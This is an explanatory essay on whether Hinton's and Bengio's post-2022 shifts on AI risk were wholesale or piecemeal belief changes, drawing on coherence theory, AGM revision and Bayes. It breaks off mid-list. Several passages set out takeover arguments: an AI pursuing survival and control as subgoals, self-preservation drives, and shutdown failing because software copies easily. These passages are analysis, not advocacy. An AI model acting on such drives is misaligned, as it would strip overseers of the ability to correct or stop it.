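# How Hinton, Bengio and other AI researchers changed their minds about AI risk after 2022: all at once or belief by belief

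## The researchers, the events of 2023 and the beliefs at issue

In the months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began to warn publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, even human extinction. The most prominent were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Both had spent decades working on the methods behind ChatGPT, and both said they had changed their minds. People who change their minds may revise many connected beliefs together, or revise one belief and then only those that depend on it.

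### The researchers

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep neural networks. A neural network is a program, loosely modelled on the brain, that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units. *Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that the idea was in disrepute when Hinton took it up as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972. He later became a professor in Toronto and a vice president at Google. According to the University of Toronto, he also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

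LeCun did postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked alongside Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, according to GeekWire. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, and he did not join the warnings about AI risk. He had much the same background as Hinton and Bengio and watched the same systems appear, so his case is the natural comparison for theirs.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, comes from outside this circle. He wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds could arise from mechanical rules. In 2023 he too said that recent AI systems had upset beliefs he had held for decades.

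### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It soon set records for how fast it grew, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to read and write from vast amounts of text.

GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023, when the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the announcement on his blog. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, scoring around the top 10 per cent of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10 per cent. The company also said that GPT-4 was still less capable than people in many real situations.

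The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, and Bengio's name headed the sample of prominent signatories that the institute printed on that date. He signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*. LeCun did not sign. "I disagree with its premise," he wrote in a since-deleted Twitter post, preserved in IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of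 'Powerful' AI*.

A signature on the pause letter shows the signer's view on policy and little else. One footnote in the letter cites both "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which criticises large language models for harms they already cause, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than people. A reader persuaded by either work could have signed.

Hinton was not among the signatories. He announced his departure from Google on 1 May in an interview with the *New York Times*, and explained on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the technology's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google" (quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He said he had also left partly because of his age, 75. He had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies before he resigned, so his not signing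 in March is poor evidence of what he believed then.

On 30 May a second non-profit organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable scale (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but leaders from Meta did not. It had more than 350 signatories at release, according to the New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The organisers write on the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* page that they wanted to make it widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and they kept the wording short for that purpose. The statement contains no date, remedy or probability, so people who put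 the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it alongside people who put it at 50 per cent.

### The argument for catastrophic risk

Hinton and Bengio defended much the same argument in 2023. Bostrom's book and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), both cited in the pause letter, had already set out versions of it. A researcher could therefore have known the argument for years while rejecting only one of its three premises.

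One premise is that AI may come to exceed human intelligence. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted soon after the extinction statement, Bengio starts from the view that brains are biological machines and that nobody has shown why people could not build a machine at least as intelligent. He adds that digital computers have an advantage in learning. Copies of one network can each study different material and then pool the results by exchanging trillions of connection strengths, whereas people share what they know through language, at a few bits per second. Hinton made the same point in a talk on 3 May 2023, which Brown covered in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

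The next claim is that such a system may seek control as a means to other ends. Here, an AI system has a goal if its training or instructions steer its behaviour toward some result. A system can reach nearly any result more easily if it keeps running, has more resources and meets less interference. So a capable system that works out its own intermediate steps, or subgoals, could include survival and control among them even if nobody asked for either. Hinton said that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". He expected that someone would eventually give AI systems the ability to create subgoals, and noted that versions of the technology like ChatGPT could already do so.

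Bengio accepted much of the objection that engineers could build AI as a tool with no goals of its own. He was quite confident that people could build a safe superhuman "oracle", a system that only answers questions. But he argued that anyone could turn even a safe oracle into an agent with little effort, and cited as proof Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that used ChatGPT's answers to pursue goals autonomously.

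The remaining premise is that nobody knows how to guarantee control. Researchers had by then worked for more than a decade on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but their results did little to reassure Bengio. People struggle to write down exactly what they want, and a system that optimises hard for an imperfect measure of it tends to drift away from what they intended. A system that understood human wishes would not necessarily act on them. Switching it off may also fail, because software is easy to copy and some people will depend on its services. Bengio presents this as an open research problem and does not claim that control is impossible.

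People can also cause a catastrophe on purpose by giving a very capable AI system a destructive goal, even if AI systems never come to seek control themselves. Hinton and Bengio worried about both risks, and it helps to distinguish them when reading their statements.

### Seven beliefs

The researchers' public statements bear on seven beliefs. Each has one example here, nearly all from the spring and summer of 2023.

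1. *Arrival time* is when a researcher expects AI to match humans at most intellectual work. Bengio's FAQ contains a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years, though for "superhuman intelligence", a somewhat higher bar.
2. *Digital superiority* is the belief that AI running on digital hardware will come to exceed human intelligence. Hinton said that he had "suddenly switched my views" on this, in an interview quoted by Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*.
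3. *Understanding* concerns present language models: whether they understand and reason, or only appear to. After trying brain teasers on ChatGPT, Hinton said it showed "way more reasoning than we thought these things could do a few years ago", according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, an undated profile.
4. The *control belief* is about whether people could keep control of AI more intelligent than they are, supposing it exists. Hinton thought that people might be able to keep such systems benevolent, then added "But maybe not", as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* records.
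5. *Own work* is whether a researcher thinks that advancing AI on its present course does good. Hinton voiced regret over his life's work in the interview of 1 May, which Fortune (2023) summarised the same day.
6. *Policy* is what a researcher thinks governments and laboratories should do about AI, for instance whether they should pause, license or restrict it. Bengio's signature on the pause letter is an example.
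7. *Overall risk* is the probability a researcher gives to an AI catastrophe such as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Hinton said in March 2023 that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity, a remark repeated in Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. That is a statement about overall risk, but not a number.

### Which beliefs follow from which

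Few of the seven beliefs entail one another. The control belief concerns what happens once the more intelligent AI exists, so it does not follow from a belief about arrival time. A person can expect that AI within five years and feel sure that engineers will control it, or expect it in a century and think control is hopeless. Believing in digital superiority likewise does not commit a person to any arrival time. Someone who thinks present models understand poorly can still expect an early arrival if they think another method will succeed soon. Bengio made this last point when he wrote that his concern did not assume that larger versions of existing systems would suffice.

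Overall risk is different, since it depends on several of the others. Bengio's FAQ makes the dependence explicit with a poll on four statements, all assuming no relevant change in society or regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
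- C: given A, someone will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, with a strong drive to preserve itself, for example.
- D: if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will prevent the catastrophe.

Writing P for the probability of each, he approximates the risk as

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent given A. P(A) roughly corresponds to an arrival time. P(C) and P(D) together cover most of the control belief, and P(B) represents deliberate misuse.

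Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher gives B, C and D a probability of 0.5 each, so that the last two factors multiply to 0.375. If the researcher gives A a 10 per cent chance, the overall risk is just under 4 per cent. If GPT-4 leads the researcher to raise that chance to 60 per cent, the risk grows sixfold to 22.5 per cent, with no change of opinion about misuse, alignment or defences. For a second researcher who is certain that defences will hold (P(D) = 1), the risk is zero before and after GPT-4. A new expected arrival time can therefore alarm a previously calm person, but only if that person already doubted that people would stay in control or that defences would hold.

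Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't settle which policy to support. Hinton and Bengio agreed about the danger but differed over what anyone could do about it. Brown reports that in the 3 May talk, Hinton said that stopping AI development might be rational but called the idea naive because companies and countries compete. Bengio had signed the pause letter five weeks earlier.

Researchers' feelings about their own work are even more loosely connected to their other beliefs about AI risk. Hinton consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. Anyone who accepts that excuse can think the overall risk is high and feel no guilt. Fortune reports that Hinton's regret was about misuse by "bad actors", and a person could feel that without worrying that AI will escape human control.

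### Wholesale and piecemeal change

In a *wholesale change*, many linked beliefs change together, including some that the new evidence does not directly concern. In a *piecemeal change*, one or a few beliefs change, and others change only if they follow from those.

A man thinks the treasurer of his tennis club is honest, clever, a safe driver and good company. He then learns that the treasurer has been stealing from the club. If he concludes only that the treasurer is dishonest and that last year's accounts were false, his change is piecemeal, because the theft is evidence for both conclusions. If by the end of the week he also thinks the treasurer is a reckless driver and a bore, his change is wholesale, because his beliefs about the treasurer have changed together even though the theft is no evidence about driving. He may even misremember his earlier opinion and think he never much liked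 the treasurer.

The question for the AI researchers is whether several of the seven beliefs changed together or one at a time. A model's score on a bar exam bears directly on understanding and arrival time, but it is almost no evidence about whether people could control a machine far more intelligent than GPT-4. If a researcher was confident of control in 2021 and despaired of it in mid-2023, with no new argument about control in between, that would suggest that several beliefs changed together. If the researcher had doubted control all along but thought the problem remote, a new arrival time alone would explain the change of mind.

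Two problems make the test less conclusive. First, a single observation can bear on two beliefs, so a simultaneous change in beliefs about understanding and arrival time does not by itself favour either account. Second, people do not always remember accurately what they used to think. Bengio wrote in his FAQ that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his estimate for superhuman intelligence from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. The new range is what he believed when he wrote the FAQ, but he was recalling the old one after he had changed his mind.

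## The view that linked beliefs changed together

Some philosophers and psychologists think a person's beliefs support one another. Evidence that conflicts with some of them may lead the person to revise the whole set, including beliefs the evidence does not directly bear on. They developed this general theory to explain scientific revolutions and court verdicts, long before ChatGPT, so Hinton and Bengio are new cases to test it on.

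### Conversion between paradigms

The best-known version of this idea comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the framework of theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. Scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within it. Occasionally, results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate until a rival appears, and scientists have to choose between the two.

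Kuhn doubted that argument alone could settle the choice between paradigms. He called the change "a conversion experience that cannot be forced", as quoted in LitCharts' study guide to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He also expected many established scientists never to convert, and Patton finds him frank about this in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*. Kuhn cited the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die". Hinton, who was 75 when he went public, is unusual by that standard.

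Kuhn compared a scientist's conversion to a new framework with a switch in perception. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box, illustrates the idea. A viewer can see either of two faces as the front one, and when their interpretation of one corner changes, their interpretation of every other corner changes with it. Kuhn acknowledged in the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View* that psychological experiments are suggestive but cannot be more than that. He gave a striking description of conversion but did not work out a mechanism for it, and critics such as the philosopher Larry Laudan denied that scientists change their whole framework at once.

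### Explanatory coherence and the chemical revolution

The philosopher Paul Thagard supplied a mechanism in *Explanatory coherence* (1989), which set out seven principles for deciding which propositions fit together. A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, what explains it, and other hypotheses that help it explain something. Two hypotheses conflict if they contradict each other or compete to explain the same evidence. On this theory, people accept a hypothesis because it belongs to the most coherent set of propositions.

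Thagard wrote a computer program, ECHO, to find that set. Each proposition becomes a unit in a small network. Linked units raise each other's activation if their propositions cohere and lower it if they conflict. The program updates all the units repeatedly until their values stop changing. Units that end with high activation stand for accepted propositions. Thagard ran ECHO on more than a dozen cases from science and law, including Antoine Lavoisier's argument for oxygen.

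Chemists before Lavoisier explained burning and rusting by the escape of an element they called phlogiston. On that theory, a burning substance should get lighter. In a sealed note deposited with the French Academy of Sciences on 1 November 1772, Lavoisier reported that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and he suspected that metals do the same when they rust. He later found that these substances combine with a gas in the air, which he named oxygen. In ECHO, the oxygen hypotheses cohere with one another and with the weight gain, and they conflict with the phlogiston hypotheses. As the network settles, the oxygen hypotheses gain activation together and the phlogiston hypotheses lose it together. Thagard extended the account in *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992) to cases in which scientists replace whole systems of concepts.

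The simulation models the comparison of two finished theories, not Lavoisier's path from one to the other, which took years. O'Rorke, Morris and Schulenburg (1989), in *Abduction and World Model Revision*, modelled the first step of that path differently. They encoded a fragment of phlogiston theory as rules and removed only the statements that led to the false prediction about weight. From the remaining rules, a program that looks for explanations hypothesised that some unknown component of the metal increases during heating, which is close to Lavoisier's idea of 1772. O'Rorke and colleagues recommended keeping basic principles, such as conservation laws, wherever possible. A local repair is therefore enough to explain the start of this revolution, even if a reorganisation describes its end. A researcher's change of mind about AI could have the same two stages, and dated statements from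 only one of them would be misleading.

### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, stated the theory in general terms. Take a finite set of elements, such as beliefs. Some pairs of elements have a constraint between them, and each constraint has a weight, a number for its strength. The task is to sort every element into one of two groups, accepted or rejected:

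- A positive constraint links two beliefs that fit together. A person satisfies it by accepting both or by rejecting both.
- A negative constraint links two beliefs that resist fitting together. A person satisfies it by accepting exactly one of them.

The most coherent outlook is the division that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight. Often no division can satisfy all of them.

A made-up example with four beliefs shows how this works. The letters and weights are illustrative and do not come from any researcher's statements.

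- P: today's AI systems are incompetent.
- N: human-level AI is near.
- D: loss of control is a live problem.
- W: my work is on a good course.

The person accepts P as a plain observation. P and N have a negative constraint of weight 3, N and D have a positive constraint of weight 2, and D and W have a negative constraint of weight 2. Rejecting N and D and accepting W satisfies all three constraints, for the highest possible total of 7. So the person thinks human-level AI is far off, does not worry about control, and is content at work.

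Now add G, the accepted evidence that ChatGPT has mastered language, with a positive constraint between G and N. If its weight is 2, nothing changes. The old outlook still scores 7, and the best outlook that includes N scores only 6. If the weight is 4, the best choice is to accept N and D and reject W:

| Choice, with G at weight 4 | P and N (3) | N and D (2) | D and W (2) | G and N (4) | Total |
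|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old outlook | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Change only N | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Change N and D, keep W | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Change N, D and W | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

ChatGPT's command of language has no direct link to D or W in this network, yet both change. The two partial changes score lower on coherence than either the old outlook or the complete new one, which is the reasoning behind the claim that a worldview changes as a whole. The example also shows why a person might ignore years of mounting evidence and then change abruptly. Evidence of weight 2 has no visible effect, evidence of weight 4 overturns three beliefs, and the tipping point is 3.

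The theory's prediction also depends on how a person searches for the best division. With n beliefs there are 2ⁿ possible divisions, so 100 beliefs allow about 1.27 × 10³⁰, too many for any mind to compare. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that there is probably no method that always solves it quickly. Among the shortcuts they compared, programs like ECHO update all the beliefs in parallel. Another method changes one belief at a time, always the one whose change adds most to the total, and stops when no single change helps. Someone who used that method from the old outlook in the table would never leave it, since changing any one belief lowers the total. Wright's *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* criticises the model for conceptual confusions about what people compute. This dispute matters here because the theory predicts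 wholesale change only for people who, in effect, reconsider many beliefs at once.

Sorting beliefs into accepted and rejected is also cruder than real opinion, since arrival time and overall risk come in degrees. The network version partly fixes this, because a unit's final activation can represent how strongly a person accepts a belief.

The table is still unrealistic in one way, because the person accepts N while continuing to accept P, which violates a constraint of weight 3. Suppose P is open to revision and rests on the record of past AI failures, with a weight of 2. After G arrives at weight 4, the old outlook scores 9, changing N, D and W while keeping P scores 10, and giving up P as well scores 11. The person therefore gives up P, the original reason for rejecting N, because the conclusion about N has changed. A real researcher could give up P without this reversal, since ChatGPT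 is also direct evidence about the competence of AI systems.

### Experiments on verdicts

In ordinary inference, people settle their premises and then draw a conclusion. Bengio's risk formula follows this order, so a higher chance of superhuman AI within ten years raises the overall risk without changing his estimate of humanity's defences. Coherence theorists expect conclusions to affect premises too, so a person who has become alarmed may start to rate the defences lower. *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999) tested whether people revise their premises to fit their conclusions.

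They asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to judge an invented libel case. A software company called Quest had gone bankrupt after an investor, Jack Smith, posted a negative message about it on an internet bulletin board. Each side made six arguments, which dealt with whether the message was true, whether it had caused the collapse, what Smith's motive was, whether he had broken a company rule, and whether society should regulate speech on the internet. The last dispute was over whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

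Before they heard of the case, the students rated each point separately, in unrelated contexts, from −5 to 5. A few minutes later they read the case, gave a verdict and rated the same points again. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings into a score for agreement with Quest. In the main analysis, 26 students decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, so the case was ambiguous, yet three quarters of them chose one of the two highest confidence ratings. The two groups' average scores were close at first, at 0.37 for those who decided for Quest and −0.20 for those who decided for Smith. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56.

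The ratings of the six points also became correlated with each other and with the eventual verdict. Only 2 of these 21 correlations were significantly positive beforehand, compared with 20 afterwards. A student who decided for Quest now tended to think that the message was false, that Smith had been vindictive and that the internet resembles a newspaper. The students had been given no new facts about the internet that could justify this last change.

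The students revised their view of the arguments while they were making up their minds, rather than after reaching a verdict. Holyoak and Simon tested this by telling 30 of their 54 students to hold off deciding, because another judge's verdict in a related case was on its way. These students gave only a preliminary leaning and rated the points. The experimenters then announced that the other verdict would not come after all, and asked for a decision and new ratings. The large shift had already happened by the interim stage, and the ratings barely changed after that.

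In a third experiment, with 80 students, Holyoak and Simon triggered the change themselves, using information that bears directly on Smith's motive. One group read that he had a history of honest criticism of companies, and another that he had a history of harming and libelling them. Of the students who read about the unscrupulous Smith, 78 per cent decided for Quest, compared with 28 per cent of those who read about the honest one. Their ratings also differed on the truth of the message, the cause of the collapse and the company rule. On the two points furthest from Smith's character, free speech and the newspaper comparison, the differences were in the expected direction but too small to rule out chance.

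Smith's past dishonesty could also have affected the students' beliefs directly, by making every claim he makes less believable. Holyoak and Simon compared statistical models of both explanations, and the model in which the change spread through the motive and the verdict fitted the ratings better. They also traced an effect into a second, unrelated case about staff bonuses, where the newspaper and telephone comparisons came up again. The effect weakened with distance, and after six steps it was estimated at only 0.04 standard deviations.

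The students misremembered their earlier opinions as closer to their current ones. At the end of the third experiment, about half an hour after the first ratings, Holyoak and Simon asked them to recall those ratings. Quest's supporters recalled an average of 0.16, when their original average was −0.10, and Smith's supporters recalled −0.81 instead of −0.34. The students' final ratings predicted the recalled ones slightly better than their original ratings did.

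These experiments are good evidence that backward revision exists, but weaker evidence about scientists like Hinton and Bengio. The students had no stake in the case, began with weak opinions (85 per cent of their average scores were between −1 and 1), and finished the whole exercise in less than an hour. Hinton and Bengio had held their views for decades and had defended them among colleagues. The closest match to their situation is the six students who reversed their preliminary leaning. Three of them changed their view of the arguments to match and three did not, but six people are too few for any conclusion. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports further evidence from later experiments, in which participants who changed their preferred decision also changed their evaluation of the facts to fit it.

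### Emotion and resistance

People are seldom neutral about their own work, and Thagard came to think that a theory of belief change had to include emotion. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Cognitive Science of Science*, he extended ECHO into a program called HOTCO ("hot coherence"), in which emotional values influence which beliefs it accepts. Simon, Stenstrom and Read also designed experiments to extend the coherence effect to motivation and to how good or bad things seem to people.

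In *Changing Minds About Climate Change*, Thagard and Findlay first simulated how the evidence supports the main conclusions about global warming, using explanatory coherence alone. They then used a model of emotional coherence to explain why some people reject those conclusions. Political and economic goals add weight to beliefs that suit them, so the same evidence can convince one person but not another.

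The four-belief example works the same way if the person's pride in a life's work is added as an accepted element, with a positive constraint of weight 2 linking it to W. When the evidence from ChatGPT arrives at weight 4, the old outlook now scores 9 and the best alternative 8. The person keeps the old outlook, although the evidence is as strong as before. The extra weight delays the change, and if stronger evidence does overturn W, the change is painful.

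Thagard and Findlay can call the rejection of climate science irrational because the evidence on warming is strong. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophe, so calling either a calm or an alarmed AI researcher irrational would assume the answer to the question in dispute. People's beliefs are also less coherent than those in the model. Some people who reject climate science claim both that the globe is cooling and that its warming is natural. They share a general distrust of the scientists, but their particular beliefs contradict each other.

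### Choosing the weights

The most damaging objection to these models is that a modeller can fit them to any outcome. In the example, a weight of 2 for G produced no change and a weight of 4 produced a wholesale one. A piecemeal change results if the pride in the life's work is kept, the weight between N and D is reduced from 2 to 1, and G is set at 5. The best choice is then to accept N, reject D and keep W, with a total of 9 against 8 for the nearest rivals. Since the same theory can produce all three possible outcomes, a biographer who already knows what happened could pick the weights to match.

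Holyoak and Simon acknowledged this limit. They simulated their third experiment with a relative of ECHO and offered the result only as proof that such a program can produce the pattern they had seen. They assumed the links between arguments in advance, based on what they thought a student would connect, and did not try to reproduce the exact numbers. The program also involved chance, so other runs of the same network would end in the opposite verdict.

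The objection counts against any attempt to explain Hinton's change of mind by drawing a network of his beliefs after the fact. It counts less against the experiments, because Holyoak and Simon assigned the information about Smith's character and then measured what else changed. If the students had changed only their view of his motive and their verdict, the coherence account would have been wrong about them. Nobody can run such an experiment on the AI researchers or measure the weights in their belief networks. The theory still gives general expectations, but these are useful only if they are fixed before the cases are considered.

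### Expectations for Hinton and Bengio

If this view is right, each man's dated statements should show several of the seven beliefs changing within a short period after November 2022, including some on which ChatGPT has little bearing. The control belief is the best test among these. A change concerning his own work would also count if it went beyond what the new arrival time and the risk of misuse could justify. A higher estimate of overall risk would not be evidence either way, because expecting AI to arrive sooner can raise it by itself.

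The partial changes in the table were unstable, so a researcher probably would not have believed for long that human-level AI was near while staying calm about control and content with their work. The timing of the changes is therefore another test, and a gap of several years between them would support the piecemeal view.

Researchers whose beliefs changed together should also have come to see old objections to AI risk as weaker, even where nobody had produced a new reply to them. They should also have come to see systems they had known for years differently. Hofstadter's report that his beliefs were collapsing comes closest to this, but it is a single report, and he gave it while the experience was fresh.

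The students remembered their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they had been. If Bengio's memory worked the same way, the earlier estimate he recalled in his FAQ of the time until superhuman intelligence would be too short, and his views would have changed more than he reported. People describing a conversion may be tempted to do the opposite and exaggerate the change. Only statements from before November 2022 can show which error, if either, a researcher made.

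## The view that one belief changed and the rest followed

A researcher who changes their mind about one question can end up with new opinions on almost everything to do with AI risk. Someone who already thought human-level AI would be dangerous will estimate a higher risk if they come to expect it sooner, and may then change their views on policy and on their own work. If Hinton and Bengio changed in this way, each worked out what followed from one new belief rather than going through a conversion.

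### Stepwise change in science

Larry Laudan made the historical case for piecemeal change in *Science and Values* (1984). He divided what a scientific community accepts into theories about the world, methods for testing them, and aims, meaning the kind of knowledge the community is trying to get. On the usual reading of Kuhn, a revolution replaces all of these together, which leaves the two sides with no common standard for judging the change. Laudan replied that they change at different times. Martinez (2018), in *Analysis of the Prevailing Views Regarding the Nature of Theory-Change*, reproduces his scheme, which looks like this in outline:

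| Stage | Theories | Methods | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | old |
| 2 | new | old | old |
| 3 | new | new | new |

At stage 2, scientists judge the new theories by the methods and aims they already had. By stage 3 they have revised their methods and aims too, and the new theories, already in place, could count as reasons for the revision. A historian who compares only stages 1 and 3 finds nothing in common and concludes that everything changed at once. Laudan thought many apparent revolutions look total for this reason.

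Laudan's scheme requires that scientists can argue about aims, which many philosophers had doubted. According to Lugg's *An Alternative to the Traditional Model?* (1986), Laudan held that scientists can criticise an aim because nobody could achieve it, or because it clashes with practices they endorse. The work of Robert Boyle, a seventeenth-century natural philosopher, is a good example, described by Chalmers in *What is this thing called Science?*. Boyle's contemporaries wanted every explanation to end in the shapes, sizes, motions and collisions of tiny particles. Using an air pump, Boyle explained the behaviour of barometers by the weight and elasticity of air. This fell short of the ideal, because he could not explain elasticity by colliding particles. Physicists kept Boyle's kind of explanation and had given up the ideal by the end of the century.

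Chalmers concludes that any part of a science can change for reasons supplied by the rest, but that nobody can make a reasoned case for changing everything at once, since "there would be no ground on which to stand". This implies that a total change of mind would be unreasoned, but leaves open whether people undergo one.

Martinez objects that a history of stepwise changes, like Laudan's, cannot rule out a total change in future. He also doubts the history, because Laudan counted only one change of aims in all of science, the late nineteenth-century shift from seeking infallible knowledge to seeking highly probable knowledge. Lugg objects that scientists rarely settle a dispute by going up a level, from facts to methods or from methods to aims. They argue back and forth and gradually reduce their disagreement. Laudan himself wrote of "a complex process of mutual adjustment" among the levels,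 a phrase that a coherence theorist could accept. The two camps may also be closer than the usual reading of Kuhn suggests. Doppelt (2006), in *Scientific Revolutions*, describes a moderate reading on which rival paradigms can share much of their language, data and problems, and even some standards.

Laudan was also writing about communities over decades, whereas Hinton and Bengio are individuals who went public within months. His warning about viewing changes from a distance still applies to them. Suppose a researcher gives one interview in 2021 and another in 2024. Between the two, she changes her view of language models in December, in March she changes her estimate of when advanced AI will arrive, and in June she changes her policy position. Each change gives her a reason for the next. Anyone who has only the two interviews will think her beliefs changed together. For Hinton and Bengio,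 then, the most useful evidence is what they said in the half-year between ChatGPT's release and the extinction statement.

### Giving up as little as possible

Logicians have tried to define the smallest change that a new belief requires. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory in 1985, and logicians call it the AGM model after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains how it works. The model represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, together with everything that follows logically from them. To accept a new sentence *p*, the person goes through these steps:

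1. Find the largest parts of the old set that do not imply "not *p*".
2. Select the best of those parts, and keep only what the selected parts have in common.
3. Add *p* and everything that now follows.

The principle behind the procedure is that people should give up beliefs only when they have to, and then as few as possible.

For instance, a researcher might believe that machines have no real command of language, that human-level AI cannot be near while they lack it, and that people could keep control of AI more intelligent than they are. She then accepts that human-level AI is near. This contradicts the first two beliefs taken together, so she has to drop at least one of them, but logic alone does not determine which. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "entrenchment", roughly how useful they are for explaining things and guiding inquiry. General principles usually rank above single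 facts, so she will probably keep the second belief and drop the first. She keeps her belief about control because it does not conflict with anything she has learned.

Logicians treat this last feature as a requirement on any sensible theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. "Severe withdrawal", a rival to the AGM model, fails this test because, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other. The encyclopedia calls this result highly implausible. A defender of piecemeal change would say the same of a theory on which researchers cannot change their minds about when advanced AI will arrive without also changing their minds about whether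 it can be controlled.

The principle of minimal change has its own problem. The AGM model includes a rule called Recovery, under which a person who gives up a belief and later regains it also regains all the beliefs lost with it. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing she had any children. A reliable source later tells the reader that Cleopatra did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe in both the son and the daughter. This is absurd, because those beliefs rested on the book, which the reader no longer trusts.

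Similarly, if ChatGPT leads an AI researcher to conclude that their sense of which tasks are hard for machines is unreliable, they may reasonably doubt every forecast they based on it. Several beliefs would then change because of one discovery, but the change would still be piecemeal, since each belief depended on the same faulty judgment.

The AGM model describes what a perfect logician is committed to believing, and was not proposed as psychology. It does not represent time, so it cannot predict how long a person takes to work out what a new belief implies. It also treats belief as all or nothing. Opinions about when advanced AI will arrive and how risky it is overall come in degrees, so for them the argument for piecemeal change relies on probability.

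### Evidence that bears on one probability

Bayes' theorem is a rule for changing a probability when new evidence comes in. Chalmers gives it in the usual form, for a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e).

P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h | e) is its probability afterwards. P(e | h) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(e) is how probable it is without that assumption. Evidence that people would expect anyway therefore gives a hypothesis little support. In Chalmers's example, a new theory of gravity gains almost no support from correctly predicting that a stone will fall.

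Bayes' theorem is easier to use with odds. The new odds on a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by a ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For GPT-4's bar exam score, the ratio is above 1 for the hypothesis that human-level AI is near, and close to 1 for the hypothesis that people could control AI far more intelligent than GPT-4. A researcher who follows the theorem will therefore revise their estimate of when human-level AI will arrive a good deal, but barely change their view on whether people could control far more intelligent AI.

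Many Bayesians let scientists start from whatever degree of belief they have. Two researchers with different starting beliefs can therefore see the same chatbot, update by the same rule and still disagree widely, without either reasoning badly. Each calculation also relies on background assumptions, so a researcher who comes to doubt one may have to revise more than the evidence alone would require.

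### Catastrophe as a chain of conditions

Overall risk follows from other probabilities, as Bengio's FAQ formula showed. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, published a different decomposition, which leaves out deliberate misuse and deals only with an AI takeover. "Transformative AI" is their term for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. They use four probabilities:

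- p₁: transformative AI arrives within a given period.
- p₂: it takes over, if it arrives. That is, AI systems make the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing, if it takes over.
- p₄: people cannot correct it, if its goals were good at the start but later turn out to be wrong.

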